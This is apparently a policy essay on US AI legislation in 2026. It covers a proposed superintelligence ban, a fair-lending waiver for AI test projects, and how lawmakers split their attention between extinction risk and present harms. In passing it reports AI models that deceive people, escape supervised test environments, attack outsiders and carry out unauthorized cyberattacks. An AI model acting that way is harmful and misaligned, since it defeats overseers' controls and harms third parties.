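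The ban would cover less capable systems than its name implies. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI, as well as systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. A further prohibition covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but some existing models can arguably deceive people, so the department might have to decide quickly whether products already on sale were legal.

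Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. But people working on extinction risk disagreed about the ban, and Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse it. Steinhauser gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

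The summary contains no provisions on discrimination, workplace surveillance or job losses. It also doesn't reserve seats for workers or civil-rights groups on the department's advisory board, which would consist of AI experts. Critics who think lawmakers rely on the wrong experts would have good reason to object, because the board would help the department decide which dangers mattered.

This differed markedly from a bill Sanders had proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that spring. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists conditions including policies to prevent job displacement, union labor on new data centers, protection against higher electricity bills, and local approval of construction. It mentions privacy and civil rights in the same sentence as "the future of humanity".

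That earlier bill also drew on predictions by technology leaders. The findings in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quote Bill Gates's forecast that within a decade humans "won't be needed for most things" and mention Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Sanders used forecasts about AI to argue for protecting workers, so dated predictions don't have to distract legislators from present harms.

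The September bill's narrower scope could be a small case of concern about superintelligence displacing broader reform. But in June, Sanders had introduced a separate bill to create a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He may have decided to address economic questions and superintelligence in different bills. That would leave workers with a bill of their own, but also let colleagues support the ban without supporting anything for workers.

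### A waiver from lending law

On September 14, nine civil-rights, housing and consumer organizations wrote to the Senate's party leaders and the two senior members of its banking committee. They objected to section 10509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency and similar assets (Common Cause and others, 2026). The section would let financial firms run "AI test projects" with exemptions from laws that would normally apply.

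A bank that wanted to try an AI system for approving mortgages, for example, could propose another way to comply with a rule. If the head of the responsible agency approved the proposal, the bank could test the system on real customers, and the agency would not enforce the waived rule against it. The agency would report to Congress on the projects but could not name the participating firms. Such programs, often called regulatory sandboxes, are supposed to help regulators learn about a new product before they write permanent rules.

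The nine groups gave four examples of what section 10509 would allow:

- A firm could ignore a customer who alleged that racial bias had lowered a home appraisal.
- A lender could stop collecting the race and ethnicity data that regulators use to detect discrimination in mortgages.
- A lender could avoid enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully rejected Black applicants who were about as creditworthy as White ones.
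- A firm could offer only expensive, inferior products in areas with many Black and Latino applicants, and better ones in areas with many White applicants.

These are worst cases, and an agency could refuse to approve any of them. But the groups complained that the bill left too much to the agency's discretion. The second example may be the most serious because it would remove the evidence needed to discover the others. A pattern like the one in Earnest's student loans could be almost impossible to find if a lender no longer collected the data and the public didn't know the lender had a waiver.

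Section 10509 also tests the Prospect's advice to rely on existing law. Wimbish and Dayen published their article a day after the nine groups sent their letter. The Senate was considering whether to let agencies waive fair-lending law, which is the kind of law that critics of extinction talk want the government to enforce.

The groups used the summer's break-ins to strengthen their argument. If models could escape a supervised test environment and attack outsiders, they reasoned, Congress should not relax the rules for testing AI on the public. The comparison is imperfect, since a program that scores mortgage applications is unlikely to break into another company. But the break-ins do show that the controls on a test can fail, and fair-lending advocates could now use evidence that had mainly supported the frontier-safety agenda.

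None of the AI-safety groups that had campaigned against federal preemption returned the support by signing the letter. They may not have been asked, and fair lending is a specialized subject. But section 10509 gave them a chance to defend protections against discrimination when their own laws were not at stake, and they did not visibly take it.

### Attention and floor time in the same weeks

The proposals and events of September overlapped closely:

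| September 2026 | Extinction and loss of control | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban; two House members introduce a bill on voluntary standards for AI agents | |
| 8 | Coxon posts his warning | |
| 10–11 | Dozens of members have called for action | House Speaker Mike Johnson plans a vote on a data-center bill |
| 14 | | Nine groups object to section 10509 |
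| 16 | Sanders hosts a briefing for senators with AI experts | |
| 23 | Sanders and Casar release the details of their ban | |
| 28 | | An electricity-cost measure is the only AI bill with a plausible chance before the election |

The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, contained voluntary standards. Common Dreams contrasted that bill with the mandatory rules that Sanders and Casar wanted.

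Coxon's warning drew far more public attention than the nine groups' letter. The warning led to national news coverage, statements from dozens of legislators and proposals for a new committee. The letter is not known to have drawn a response anywhere near that size, and it is unclear what the Senate later did with section 10509. A critic could reasonably say that Congress was debating a hypothetical future while it considered a concrete loss of civil-rights protection.

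But the difference in attention doesn't prove that the warning drew attention away from the letter. A letter about section 10509 of a bill on digital assets would probably have received little coverage in any month. The groups were also objecting to an existing draft, so the section was probably in the bill before Coxon's post. His warning might have distracted someone who would otherwise have fought the section, but no senator or aide is known to have dropped the issue for that reason. A better test would compare this letter's reception with that of similar letters in quieter months.

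Floor time is a more direct measure of lawmakers' attention than news coverage, and it showed the opposite pattern. Johnson planned to bring a narrow bill on regulating data centers to the House floor the week after Coxon's warning, but gave no sign of a broader push on AI. Data centers' effects on electricity bills and the environment are existing harms, and civil-rights and AI ethics groups had included energy use among their concerns since 2023. The AI bill that House leaders scheduled during the most intense period of extinction warnings was therefore part of the present-harms agenda.

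On September 28, as the Senate began its last week before the elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs. Such a measure would do nothing for someone rejected for a job by a biased program. It probably had a better chance of passing because higher utility bills affect voters in every district, and Republican leaders could support it without regulating AI models.

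*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before but had no quick path to doing so. President Trump was one obstacle. At the United Nations that month, he attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race the United States had to win. His opposition made a major frontier-safety law unlikely, whatever happened to the bills on present harms.

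State governments moved faster. Newsom acted on both agendas within two weeks. On September 18 he signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and twelve days later he signed several of the unions' AI bills. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his own plan to regulate AI.

### From the election to December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control on January 3, 2027. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) opens with models that carry out unauthorized cyberattacks and might one day escape human control. Extinction evidently remained a political issue after the September headlines faded, but by then lawmakers had found another AI story to investigate.

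*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected lawmakers' statements about their planned investigations. Its latest entries on November 24 were all about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Members wanted to know whether the company had complied with limits on exports to China and what role the Trump administration had played in Huang's return.

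Hendrix and Jackson sort the planned investigations into ten categories. These include data centers, surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security, and privacy, all of which concern existing harms. No category is specifically about discrimination, work or loss of control. Investigations are only part of a legislature's business, but this list suggests that scandals and competition with China may take more of lawmakers' time away from present AI harms and AGI risk than those two issues take from each other.

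The hearings in early December fit that pattern. On December 1 a House subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is "improving American lives", according to the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026). Two days later the Senate Banking Committee was due to hold a hearing on Nvidia. The Associated Press reported that day that Huang had acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China.

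The banking committee's chair, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, were two of the four senators the nine groups had written to about section 10509. They had a strong reason to question Huang, because chip exports affect national security. But warnings of extinction do little to explain why a committee responsible for fair lending was spending one of its last hearing days of the year on Nvidia.

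The kill-switch bill proposed in September was still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and Sanders was still calling for a pause and a ban. Newsweek also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. These results could help supporters of almost any AI bill, since they don't show which guardrails people want first.

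In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Their choice of committee could greatly affect efforts to address present harms. Gallego's proposed committee would cover workers and civil rights. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) instead proposes a panel of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. That danger may justify a dedicated committee, but if Congress created the narrower panel, supporters of a bill on hiring or lending software would still need time and staff from the permanent committees.

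Other plans for 2027 mixed the two agendas. Broadband Breakfast reported that Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who had called regulating AI "so straightforward" during the September alarm, was planning a "mega" bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan went further and called for an immediate pause on both advanced AI models and data-center construction, as Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Her proposal would address fears of losing control of AI and complaints from communities near data centers, but a pause on new models would not correct the lending and hiring software already in use.
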